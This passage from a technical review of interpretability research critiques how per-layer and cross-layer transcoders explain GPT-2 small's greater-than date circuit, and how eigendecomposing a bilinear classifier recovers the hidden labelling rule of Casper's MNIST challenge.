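The curves are limited evidence for the input half. They cover only three features, with one head and ten MLP 0 features for each. The researchers also rescaled and shifted the start-year scores to fit the plots, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their sizes. A more direct check would be to test how closely the score calculated from weights follows each feature's activations on all 100 prompts. The researchers already had those activations from the variance ranking, but the paper does not give this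 comparison.

### Features compared with neurons

A transcoder is worth the extra training only if its description is simpler than one in terms of neurons. To compare the two descriptions, Dunefsky and colleagues took the 100 features and the 100 neurons in layer 10 with the highest variance on the date prompts. For each k from 1 to 100, they kept the top k features or neurons, set all the others to zero, and measured the average probability difference. They also measured it for the intact model, the model with the full transcoder in place of MLP 10, and the model with MLP 10 removed.

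Their scores are not directly comparable with the 81.7 per cent that Hanna and colleagues reported, because their scores use probabilities calculated over the 100 two-digit tokens alone. This excludes any probability that the model gives to other tokens. If a model puts 0.80 on correct years, 0.10 on incorrect years and 0.10 on other tokens, this raises its score from 0.70 to about 0.78. Their prompts also differ and include 1799, for which no two-digit ending is correct, so every model scores −1.

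With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level. At 24 features, the transcoder's score dropped sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the drop to the 24th feature in the ranking, number 5315, and replotted the results without it. The transcoder then did better but still did not recover the original model's full performance.

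The phrase "most of the original performance" could mislead here, because removing MLP 10 entirely lowers the score by at most about 0.2 and leaves roughly three quarters of it. The plot of all these scores, including the one for the model without MLP 10, runs from 0.65 to 0.85.

Suppose the intact model scored 0.85, the model without MLP 10 scored 0.65, and the model with a few features in place of MLP 10 scored 0.80. The features would have preserved 94 per cent of the total score but only 75 per cent of what MLP 10 adds. The second figure is the relevant one for judging how well the features describe MLP 10, and the paper does not calculate it.

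The small effect of removing MLP 10 does not necessarily conflict with the original study, in which patching its direct route to the logits cut performance by 56 per cent. The 01 replacement used there pushes the model towards wrong answers, while replacement with zeros only removes MLP 10's contribution to the right ones. Zeros can also put later components in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zero replacement performed poorly in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. That experiment tested whole circuits, so it does not invalidate this comparison, but it is a reason not to rely much on small differences in score.

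Ranking by variance may have understated how well a few neurons can describe the circuit. A neuron whose activation varies a lot can rank high even if its output has almost no effect on the predicted years. The same is true of transcoder features, such as feature 5315, but nobody knows whether the problem is equally large for both. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the answer instead. Ranking both neurons and features that way would better test which gives the shorter description.

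Even if the greater-than computation could clearly be described with fewer transcoder features than neurons, that would not show that GPT-2 small itself computes with those features. The transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, and it has eight times as many to choose from as there are neurons.

### Was it fair to remove feature 5315?

Dunefsky and colleagues disclosed the removal and plotted the scores with and without the feature, which shows that the features' lead at small k does not depend on the removal. They also gave a reason for removing the feature besides the bad score. The top three features favour some years over others, whereas feature 5315 raises the logits of all the years by similar amounts, which might explain why it does not help.

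This explanation is incomplete, because raising every year's logit by the same amount would not change the score. The probabilities cover only the year tokens, and adding a constant to all the logits does not change them. The harm must have another cause, and there are three untested possibilities. The feature's effect is not perfectly flat, since its plot spans 0.75 to 1.10, and a high activation would magnify the differences. The feature might also act through layer 11, or add so much to the final vector that normalisation shrinks every other contribution.

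Whether the feature is harmful also depends on the measure. A feature that raises all two-digit years could help the model predict a year rather than some other token. The score that Hanna and colleagues used would partly reflect this benefit, because it counts probability lost to other tokens, but the score in the transcoder experiment does not reflect it.

The main problem with the removal is that the researchers chose the feature and measured the improvement on the same 100 prompts. Given enough components, it is usually possible to find one whose removal raises a score. They did not search for harmful neurons in the same way, which makes it unfair to compare the improved transcoder curve with the neuron curve. A fairer comparison would use some of the start years to choose which features and neurons to remove, following the same procedure for both, and report the scores on the remaining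 years.

A transcoder that performs the task better also doesn't necessarily imitate the network better. If feature 5315 reflects something in MLP 10 that works against the right answer, a faithful transcoder should include it, and deleting it raises the score but makes the description less accurate. If the feature is instead an error of the transcoder, deleting it corrects the description. Comparing the transcoder's output with the real MLP's output on the date prompts, with and without the feature, would help to distinguish these cases. Until somebody does this, the curve that includes the feature is the better measure of what the method found, and the curve without it suggests a reasonable hypothesis about what went wrong.

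### What the method leaves unexplained

Dunefsky and colleagues list three main limits, the first of which is that their analysis takes attention patterns as given. It can show what head 9.1 passes on from the start year, but not why the head attends to the start year rather than to "war" or "lasted". This is a large omission for the greater-than circuit, because the model could not begin the comparison if the head attended to the wrong token.

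*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to fill this gap by training additional transcoders on GPT-2 for the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot product determines how strongly a head attends to a position. These transcoders represent each token with about 10 to 20 active features and learn to reproduce the attention pattern of every head. In principle, they would also let one use features to explain which token a head attends to, but they add another approximation.

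The second limit is approximation error. Judged by prediction loss, transcoders were about as unfaithful to the model as sparse autoencoders. The researchers did not examine what the errors consist of, but one of their other analyses shows an example. A feature in layer 8 had an activation of 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The feature still responded to "caught", but its activation differed much less between the two grammatical uses. A similar error in the date circuit could leave a feature still responding to numbers but blur the boundary between one year and the next, which the task depends on.

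Dunefsky and colleagues describe only a few circuits in detail, and say that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results. Apart from the greater-than circuit, these were blind studies of single features that had no published circuit.

Later work also casts doubt on the comparison with neurons. The case for transcoders rested partly on the view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* lists among the main obstacles to reading a network from its weights. In October 2026, Cammarata disputed that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found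 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. The evidence is more modest for GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Cammarata judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in that model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda, a co-author of the transcoder paper, doubts that such findings can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

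These results weaken the assumption that a longer list of neurons must be harder to understand, though they don't change how many neurons Dunefsky and colleagues needed to match a handful of features. A description in terms of the network's own neurons also has no approximation error.

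## Cross-layer transcoders applied to the same circuit

The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the greater-than test with a newer type of transcoder in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, published on 11 June 2025 with Loeffler as lead author. Goodfire applied the method of Ameisen and colleagues to GPT-2 small and compared the resulting features with the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had described.

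### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Dunefsky and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, each of which approximates the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder approximates the outputs of all of a model's MLPs together. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the approximated output of that layer's MLP and every later one, using a separate decoder vector for each MLP.

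The feature activations at layer k, written a(k), come from an encoder like that of a per-layer transcoder. If the columns of W_dec(k→ℓ) are those features' decoder vectors for MLP ℓ, the imitation of that MLP's output, leaving out biases, is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

In GPT-2 small, a feature in layer 8 has four decoder vectors, for MLPs 8 to 11. A single activation scales all four.

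This design shortens explanations because neighbouring layers often contain near-copies of the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path of Copenhagen features through per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. But if the original model passes the information along step by step, the shorter path misdescribes the computation.

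Cross-layer transcoders also tend to leave less of the computation unexplained. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds, with similar numbers of parameters, on GPT-2. The cross-layer ones generally did better, though not dramatically.

### What an attribution graph records

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the features active at each position, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes. An edge from one feature to another is the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one, summed over all the linear routes between them, including routes through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this contribution much as Dunefsky and colleagues did. A pruning step then removes most of the nodes that have little influence on the output.

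Error nodes represent the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. Adding them back makes the substitute model's output match the original exactly on the chosen prompt, however poor the predictions are, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. An exact match therefore doesn't measure how much the features explain. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there.

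The graph therefore describes one run and is not a weight-based reading. Its edges depend partly on input-invariant connections, but these were not analysed separately. Goodfire selected features by their effects on one prompt and interpreted them using about 100 more, so the experiment mainly tests whether a cross-layer transcoder learns sensible features, and is a weaker test of what we can learn from the weights alone.

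### The experiment

Goodfire trained its transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer, twice as many as the transcoder in the previous test, and 589,824 in total. About 79 are active on an average token.

The transcoder's token accuracy was 59 per cent. In the work that Goodfire followed, token accuracy measures how often a model's most likely next token stays the same when all its MLPs are replaced. By that definition, the most likely token changes about four times in ten on ordinary text. Goodfire gives no figure for date prompts.

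The graph was for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of its features form paths from the token "11" to the final position, most densely in later layers. This broadly agrees with the original circuit, in which attention heads carry the start year forward and late MLPs use it. The graph can't be used to check the published list of heads, because attention heads are not nodes in it.

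For each of the ten most likely next tokens, Goodfire took the 16 features with the largest contributions, which gave 160 before it removed duplicates. It then ran the model on start years from across the century. For start year YY and possible end year ZZ, a feature's direct contribution is

a(YY) × (d · u(ZZ)),

where a(YY) is the feature's activation, d is the sum of its decoder vectors and u(ZZ) is the unembedding vector of the end year. A heatmap of these numbers has one row per start year and one column per end year.

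The researchers then chose by hand the features that seemed clearest or most interesting. They show nine:

| Feature | Start years for which it acts | End years it raises | End years it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Little variation | Above 12, especially above 60 | Below 12 |
| 407684 | Little variation | Above about 15 | Below about 15 |
| 451291 | Many, with gaps | Mostly above 39 | Includes some near 72 and 80 |
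| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 | Above about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Not described |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, in about the same range | Larger years |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years | Odd years |
| 456115 | Not described | Multiples of 5 | Years ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 |
| 475549 | Mainly some ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 | Not described |

The nine features in the table were chosen by hand, so the table is a poor guide to the whole set. Some rank high for particular endings. Feature 425104 makes the largest contribution to "18", and feature 399423 ranks sixth of 146 for "20". But Goodfire does not report how many of the remaining features were interpretable, or what share of the model's preference for later years these nine account for.

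### How different are the features from the neurons?

Goodfire found the two broadest features puzzling. Feature 425104 raises 62 as an end year even when the start year is 90, although a greater-than comparison should favour years after 90. Goodfire contrasts this with three neurons from the original study that it says show clear greater-than behaviour.

That contrast rests partly on a misreading. Hanna and colleagues said explicitly that no individual neuron computes greater-than, and no single transcoder feature can either, for the same reason. The start year affects only a(YY), so each row of a feature's heatmap is the same pattern multiplied by a different non-negative number. The feature therefore cannot reverse the pattern, and it can raise 62 after a start year of 11 but leave it unchanged after 90 only if it is inactive for 90. As with the neurons in MLP 10, several features must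 compute the comparison together, for example with narrow features correcting broad ones for particular start years.

The original study also found neurons that resemble the broad features, so both studies have components that are largely insensitive to the start year. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues say that the effects of many of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 hardly change with the start year. The fourth most important neuron always raises later years, much as feature 425104 does. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others.

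The narrow features are a better candidate for a difference, because none of the neurons that Hanna and colleagues describe acts for a single start year, as feature 349410 does. Feature 402486 also looks like a difference, since it promotes small numbers in a task that calls for larger ones, but it may be useful. For a war that began in 1711, promoting end years up to about 26 and suppressing later ones would help produce the drop in probability that GPT-2 small shows after 15 to 20 years, although other features would have to suppress the years before 11. Goodfire did not test this.

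### What the features respond to in ordinary text

Goodfire also looked at the passages that most activate each feature. Feature 425104 activates in dense lists of dates, just before the later years, and in one case the later date is in Roman numerals. Feature 407684 activates before large numbers in general, including prices and percentages. These examples suggest a comparison with earlier numbers, but the heatmaps show hardly any dependence on the start year.

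Goodfire suggests that the heatmaps miss interactions between features. A simpler possibility that would fit both observations is that a feature detects contexts where a larger number is likely to follow and promotes large numbers there, without comparing anything. Every prompt in the test is such a context, whatever its start year.

Ameisen and colleagues report that they mislabelled features in their study of addition when they relied only on text examples like these. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in the text, but it detected that one of the numbers being added ended in 6 and the other in 9.

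### The parity feature

The most unexpected result is feature 399423, which activates when the start year is odd, promotes even end years and suppresses odd ones. Goodfire mentions parity features in the plural but shows only this one.

In ordinary text, the feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example at "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire infers that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as a special case. One heatmap and a few passages are limited evidence for this, and the feature might equally combine two unrelated uses. Goodfire reports no experiment that changed the feature's activation to measure the effect.

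A language model could still plausibly represent parity. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the number embeddings of several kinds of language model, and also in how often number tokens occur in text. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports similar periods inside GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on multiplication. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that neurons that respond to a sum with one of these periods often affect the output with the same period. These results make features for even numbers and multiples of 5 less surprising, but they don't show that GPT-2 small uses such features to complete dates.

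The parity feature might also belong to a mechanism for counting up by one, since the number after an odd number is even. Feature 475549, for example, is active mainly for some years ending in 1 and promotes years ending in 2. Head 9.1, which is in the published circuit, promotes the next item in a sequence and could provide input to such features. This link is also untested.

### Why do the two accounts differ?

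The choice of "1711" clearly shaped the list. An attribution graph contains only features that are active on its prompt, so every selected feature had to respond to a start year of 11. The start-year ranges and patterns in the table all include 11, which is odd, ends in 1, is below 27 and lies between 6 and 14. A feature that acts only for start years in the 60s could not appear, however important it is.

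This explains which narrow features appeared, but not why there are narrow features. Goodfire suspects that many similar features exist for other start years, and that combining prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the original. Goodfire's template also differs slightly from the one Hanna and colleagues used, which has "the year" before the final "17". Wu and colleagues found that different wordings can activate different circuits for this task, so the template may contribute too.

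**Summing the decoder vectors.** Goodfire warns that direct logit attribution may not transfer well to features with several outputs. But summing a feature's decoder vectors is correct for direct effects, because the final residual stream contains the sum of all the MLP outputs. Summing also cannot explain the insensitivity to the start year. One activation scales all of a feature's decoder vectors, so examining them separately could show that they raise different end years, but their effects would still vary with the start year in the same way.

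The sum makes it harder to compare a feature with a neuron. A neuron in MLP 10 writes to the residual stream once, while a layer 8 feature may raise the logits for large years through one decoder vector and lower them through another, and the heatmap shows only the net effect. It also leaves out the feature's effects through later features or heads, which matters because MLP 8 in the original circuit works mostly through other MLPs.

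The transcoder may have missed part of the computation (replacement error). Goodfire kept the original MLP outputs when it measured activations on each date prompt, so errors in early layers did not build up and distort later features. But the part of the MLPs' output that depends most on the start year could still lie in the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues say error nodes are often so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits. Goodfire does not say how much the error nodes contribute on these prompts.

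Training for sparsity encourages narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that one of their models completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as their transcoders grew. Lindsey and colleagues, who include members of the Goodfire team, attribute the narrow features in the greater-than test to sparsity training.

They add that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Hanna and colleagues had found the start years laid out in order. A sparse transcoder could split that ordering into separate features, each covering a short range of years, and feature 461858 would be one of them. The result would be more complicated than the original account but would not contradict it.

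A transcoder can also learn a feature that has no counterpart in the network. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each input. When a single input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input, although the function treats it like any other. Feature 349410, which acts only for 11, might be an artefact of this kind, but its heatmap would look the same whether or not it was.

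Cross-layer transcoders also risk skipping steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests this on a small network that its authors built by hand and described in an earlier post. The network takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but it did so by learning a lookup table in the first layer and used no features in the second.

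The sparsity penalty helps explain why. A feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty, whereas a new feature in a later layer adds a penalty for its own activation. The researchers also trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They call this indirect evidence, since nobody knows the correct number for each layer.

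The greater-than features partly fit this pattern. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8, which is consistent with numbering the features layer by layer. If they are numbered that way, all nine take their input in layers 7, 8 or 9, and none in layer 10, where Hanna and colleagues studied the neurons most closely. The nine can still write to the output of MLP 10, but a layer 8 feature cannot respond to what MLPs 8 and 9 compute, and path patching showed that MLP 10 relies heavily on both. The transcoder may therefore present a computation with several steps as a single step. Nine hand-picked features are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to check it.

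Hanna and colleagues' original account was incomplete, and their methods would have had great difficulty detecting parity. After a start year of 11, the correct endings include 44 even and 44 odd years, and the wrong endings include 6 of each, so moving probability from odd years to even ones hardly changes the probability difference. Cutoff sharpness is no better at detecting parity, because the two years it compares are always both odd or both even.

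Their replacement prompts could also miss a component that responded only to parity, meaning whether the year was odd or even. The replacement start year ended in 01, which is odd, so such a component would give the same output for 1701 as for 1711. The absence of parity from the original circuit is therefore not evidence against the new feature. The original study set out to explain how the model prefers later years, and its account could still be correct if the model also has a parity mechanism.

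### Experiments that could settle the question

One useful check would need no new training. For every start year, researchers could add up the direct contributions of all the active features, not just the selected ones, and separately add up those of the error nodes. They could then compare both totals with the output of the real MLPs, which promotes years after the start year. If the features reproduce that pattern, the two studies mostly break down the same output in different ways. If the pattern is mainly in the errors, the transcoder has not captured the computation that produces it.

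Selecting features from prompts with many different start years would show how much the results depend on "1711". If this reveals narrow features for other ranges that together cover the century, Goodfire's guess is right. One could test whether the transcoder skips steps by replacing the signal from MLP 9 to MLP 10 and checking whether the features predict the resulting change. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same text would provide a comparison.

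A test of parity should begin with whether GPT-2 small itself gives even endings more probability than the neighbouring odd ones after odd start years, and whether the difference shrinks or reverses after even start years. If so, removing feature 399423's contribution from the real model should reduce the effect. If there is no such difference, the feature may be an artefact, or other parts of the network may cancel its effect. Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs as hypotheses that need interventions like this removal, and Goodfire reports no such interventions.

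Other researchers could now run these tests without building the tools from scratch, because *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and producing attribution graphs. On GPT-2 and a small Llama model, its transcoders explain about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs they are trained to reproduce.

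## A bilinear classifier trained on a hidden MNIST rule

Approximation error made the results of both transcoder tests on GPT-2 small harder to interpret. Bilinear layers avoid this error because one can rewrite their weights exactly in a form that is easier to read. Pearce and colleagues tested this approach on an image classifier trained with a hidden labelling rule. The rule came from a public challenge that two other researchers had already solved on a different network.

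### Rewriting a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and W′, and computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (W′x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using such layers to make transformers easier to analyse. A ReLU layer in effect multiplies each neuron's input by 1 or 0, and the only general way to find these multipliers is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, one can treat Wx as the multipliers and W′x as the values they act on. The multipliers are then a linear function of the input, so one can calculate how each part of the input affects them.

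The change doesn't seem to hurt performance much. Sharkey cites a comparison of language models about the size of GPT-2 small, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU layers with the same number of parameters.

Let w and w′ be matching rows of the two matrices. The corresponding output is

(w · x)(w′ · x) = Σ wᵢw′ⱼ xᵢxⱼ, summed over all pairs of inputs i and j.

The output is therefore a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The weights form a square table called the interaction matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j, wᵢw′ⱼ, multiplies the product of inputs i and j.

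Part of this table is redundant. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the total of the two corresponding entries matters. Any interaction matrix B can be split into two parts:

B = ½(B + Bᵀ) + ½(B − Bᵀ),

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. The first part is symmetric. In the second, antisymmetric part, the entry for inputs 1 and 2 is minus the entry for inputs 2 and 1, so the two contributions cancel for every x. Removing the antisymmetric part leaves the output unchanged.

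For example, let w = (1, 1) and w′ = (1, −1). The output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². Both rows of the interaction matrix are (1, −1), and its symmetric part has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). For the input (3, 1), the original formula gives 4 × 2 = 8, and the symmetric part gives 9 − 1 = 8.

### From the interaction matrix to patterns

A single output of the layer rarely means much, so in a classifier one usually wants to explain a logit, which is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. Its interaction matrix, Q, is the same weighted sum of the outputs' interaction matrices. To study why the network prefers one answer over another, one can subtract one logit's matrix from the other's. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition* that the difference is still symmetric, so the next step works for it too.

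That step is eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses: Qv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues. One can therefore write the output as

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)².

Each term compares the input with one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed weight, the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with positive eigenvalues raise the output and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. No term combines different patterns, so one can examine each pattern separately. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, their terms approximate the whole sum well.

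In the example above, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue −1. The input (3, 1) gives 1 × 3² − 1 × 1² = 8 again.

Because of the square, v and −v describe the same term. An input that matches either the positive or the negative entries of v gives a large term, but if it matches both equally, the two contributions cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

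The classifier also has a matrix E that turns the image p into the bilinear layer's input, x = Ep. Since v · Ep = (Eᵀv) · p, one can display any eigenvector v as the image Eᵀv. In these images, positive and negative pixels have different colours.

### Casper's challenge

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set the challenge in February 2023. Casper thought that interpretability researchers too often picked models and tasks that suited their methods, and wanted to give them a problem they had not chosen. Entrants received a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) trained to sort MNIST digits into two classes. They had to find the function that produced the labels and explain how the network worked.

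They had the network and the MNIST images, but not the labels. Casper told them that there were two classes, that the network was right on 95.58 per cent of test images, and that the labelling function was simple. The last hint was an image of a handwritten 1.

Casper later gave the answer in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The function compares each image with that 1 by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in brightness across all pixels. It labels the image 1 if the distance is small or large, and 0 if it is in between. This report calls the two labels True and False, as Pearce and colleagues do.

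An image far from the target is close to the target's complement, which is the target with light and dark swapped. Suppose every target pixel is either 0 or 1. If a target pixel is 0 and the matching input pixel has brightness 0.3, it differs from the target by 0.3 and from the complement by 0.7. The two differences always add up to 1, so increasing an image's distance from the target reduces its distance from the complement by the same amount.

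### The solution on the original network

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) began their solution with the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They projected its activations onto the two dimensions along which the activations varied most. The points formed a V, with images the network classified as False near the corner and images it classified as True along the two arms.

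They then generated the image that most strongly activates each neuron. Many of these resembled a 1 or its negative. The hint image lay further along one arm than any other image. The furthest image along the other arm was a 0, which did not help, but the complement of the hint image fit that arm perfectly.

Finding the exact criterion took some trial and error. If t is the hint image and p the input, the score they settled on is

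s = p · (t − ½),

where ½ is subtracted from every pixel of t. Their rule is that an image is False if s lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and True otherwise. It agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images. The network itself makes mistakes on more than 4 per cent of test images, so the researchers did not expect a simple rule to do much better. Casper confirmed that it was the right answer.

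The score looks different from L1 distance, but for a purely black and white target the two are equivalent. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel's difference from the target is pᵢ where tᵢ = 0 and 1 − pᵢ where tᵢ = 1. In both cases this equals tᵢ − 2pᵢ(tᵢ − ½). Adding up the pixels gives

L1 distance = (sum of the target's pixels) − 2s.

The match is close but not exact because the real target has some grey pixels. The formula also explains the 0 at the end of the second arm. No MNIST digit looks like a bright square with a dark 1 in it, so the images closest to the complement are those with many bright pixels outside the target's stroke.

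Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested how the network applies the rule. They identified 48 neurons that detect similarity to the target and 31 that detect similarity to the complement, and considered the other 121 useless. Setting the detectors to zero gave misleading results. The complement detectors have a baseline below zero, so this raised them to zero and pushed almost every image into the True class.

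The researchers therefore set each neuron to its lowest activation across all images. For images closer to the target, removing the target detectors reduced performance to chance, while removing the complement detectors made almost no difference. The reverse was true for images closer to the complement.

In their final test, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that was equivalent under their explanation. For example, a target detector that should be inactive received its activation from another image on which it should also be inactive. When they replaced all the neurons' activations at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same. The original network therefore has a well-supported mechanistic explanation as well as a known labelling rule.

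### Why one squared term can express the rule

A two-pixel image shows the basic idea. Let the target be (1, 0) and its complement (0, 1), and take the eigenvector v = (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1. The target gives v · x = 1/√2 and the complement gives −1/√2, so both score ½ after squaring. The images (0, 0) and (1, 1) score 0. Any threshold between 0 and ½ separates the images that should be True from those that should be False.

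This eigenvector points in the direction of the target minus its complement. It is also proportional to t − ½, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used in their score.

The two-pixel case is unusually tidy because half of the target is bright. A handwritten 1 is mostly dark, like the three-pixel target (1, 0, 0). The complement of this target is (0, 1, 1), and the target minus its complement is d = (1, −1, −1). The table gives the results for six of the eight black-and-white images; the other two follow the same pattern.

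| Image | L1 distance from target | d · p | (d · p)² | (d · p + ½)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1, 1), the complement | 3 | −2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Squaring d · p alone fails because (0, 1, 0) gets the same score as the target but should be False. Adding ½ before squaring fixes this.

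A bilinear layer can make this adjustment if it has biases, which are constants added before the multiplication:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (W′x + c) = Wx ⊙ W′x + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ W′x + b ⊙ c.

The result has a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. The earlier algebra still applies if one adds an input that always equals 1 and treats the biases as its weights.

The rule also needs a threshold. If the only sizeable eigenvalue is positive and there is no constant to subtract, the logit for True can never fall below the logit for False, so the network would never answer False.

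The same form works for the full images. The band that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found is centred on −12,533.5 and extends 4,771.5 to either side, so their rule says that an image is True when

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5².

That is one squared linear function of the pixels, with an offset and a threshold.

### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues trained a new classifier with one bilinear layer on the task and decomposed the difference between the True and False logits. They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or close to zero. The image of its eigenvector shows the target in one colour and the complement in the other, and they report that this eigenvector alone is enough to perform the task.

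Two other eigenvectors stood out slightly. The researchers think these reflect mild overfitting, where the network learns accidental patterns in its training images. The one with a negative eigenvalue seemed to penalise diagonal shapes. Regularisation can suppress such small terms. In the researchers' image classifiers generally, weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, could reduce the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues to zero.

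Biases greatly improved performance on this task, as one would expect for a rule that needs an offset and a threshold. Pearce and colleagues left them out of their other models because they made no useful difference there. They also warn that training often fails to make good use of constants and relies on quadratic terms instead. A network could therefore learn the right rule but spread its threshold over extra eigenvectors, which would make the rule harder to recognise.

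Compared with the original solution, the reading was very direct. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed the MNIST images, a hint and several rounds of guesswork. With a trained bilinear network, the template comes out of one standard calculation on the weights. (It does not matter that the calculation cannot tell v from −v, because the rule treats the target and its complement alike.)

The template is only part of the rule, however. The eigenvector does not give the two cutoffs, which depend on the eigenvalue and the constants, or show which similarity measure the labels use. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule in terms of cosine similarity, which ignores an image's brightness, whereas Casper used L1 distance. In the two-pixel example, the faint image (0.1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 to the target, but its L1 distance is 0.9, almost as large as a blank image's. The two rules would therefore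 label it differently even though they use the same template.

### A match to the rule, not to the original circuit

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not work on Casper's convolutional network. They replaced that network with one designed for the method, so their result cannot be checked against the detectors that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found.

The two networks appear to apply the rule in different ways. In simplified form, the original network computes

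max(0, s + 7,762) + max(0, −17,305 − s).

The first term stands for the target detectors and the second for the complement detectors. Each is zero until the score passes its cutoff. The bilinear network instead uses a single term, (s + offset)², for both sides. The two mechanisms produce nearly the same labels, so the labelling rule can't be used to tell them apart.

The lack of a known circuit is less serious for the bilinear network than it would be for a transcoder, because the eigendecomposition is an exact rewriting of the layer and so cannot describe a computation that the layer does not perform. The experiment tested and confirmed that the network had learned the rule, and that the rule was visible in a few eigenvectors instead of being scattered over many.

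The task was also easier than Casper's original challenge because the labels were available. Casper's entrants did not have them, though they could have trained a bilinear network on the original network's outputs, including its errors. Training a one-layer bilinear network amounts to fitting a quadratic function to labelled images, so anyone with the labels could instead fit one by ordinary regression and decompose that. It would be useful to know whether this simpler procedure finds the template equally well.

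The original challenge had a similar weakness. Casper regretted providing the image, because it let one person find the labelling function by experimenting with the network, without any mechanistic interpretability. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for language models, is designed to measure what interpretability tools add in such cases. It fine-tunes each model to follow a decision tree that uses some of ten named fields. Agents then predict the model's decisions on new inputs from its answers to a set of queries, with or without a tool's output on the same queries. A similar comparison for the MNIST rule would show how much one can learn from the weights beyond what the answers reveal.

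### How much the rule favoured the method

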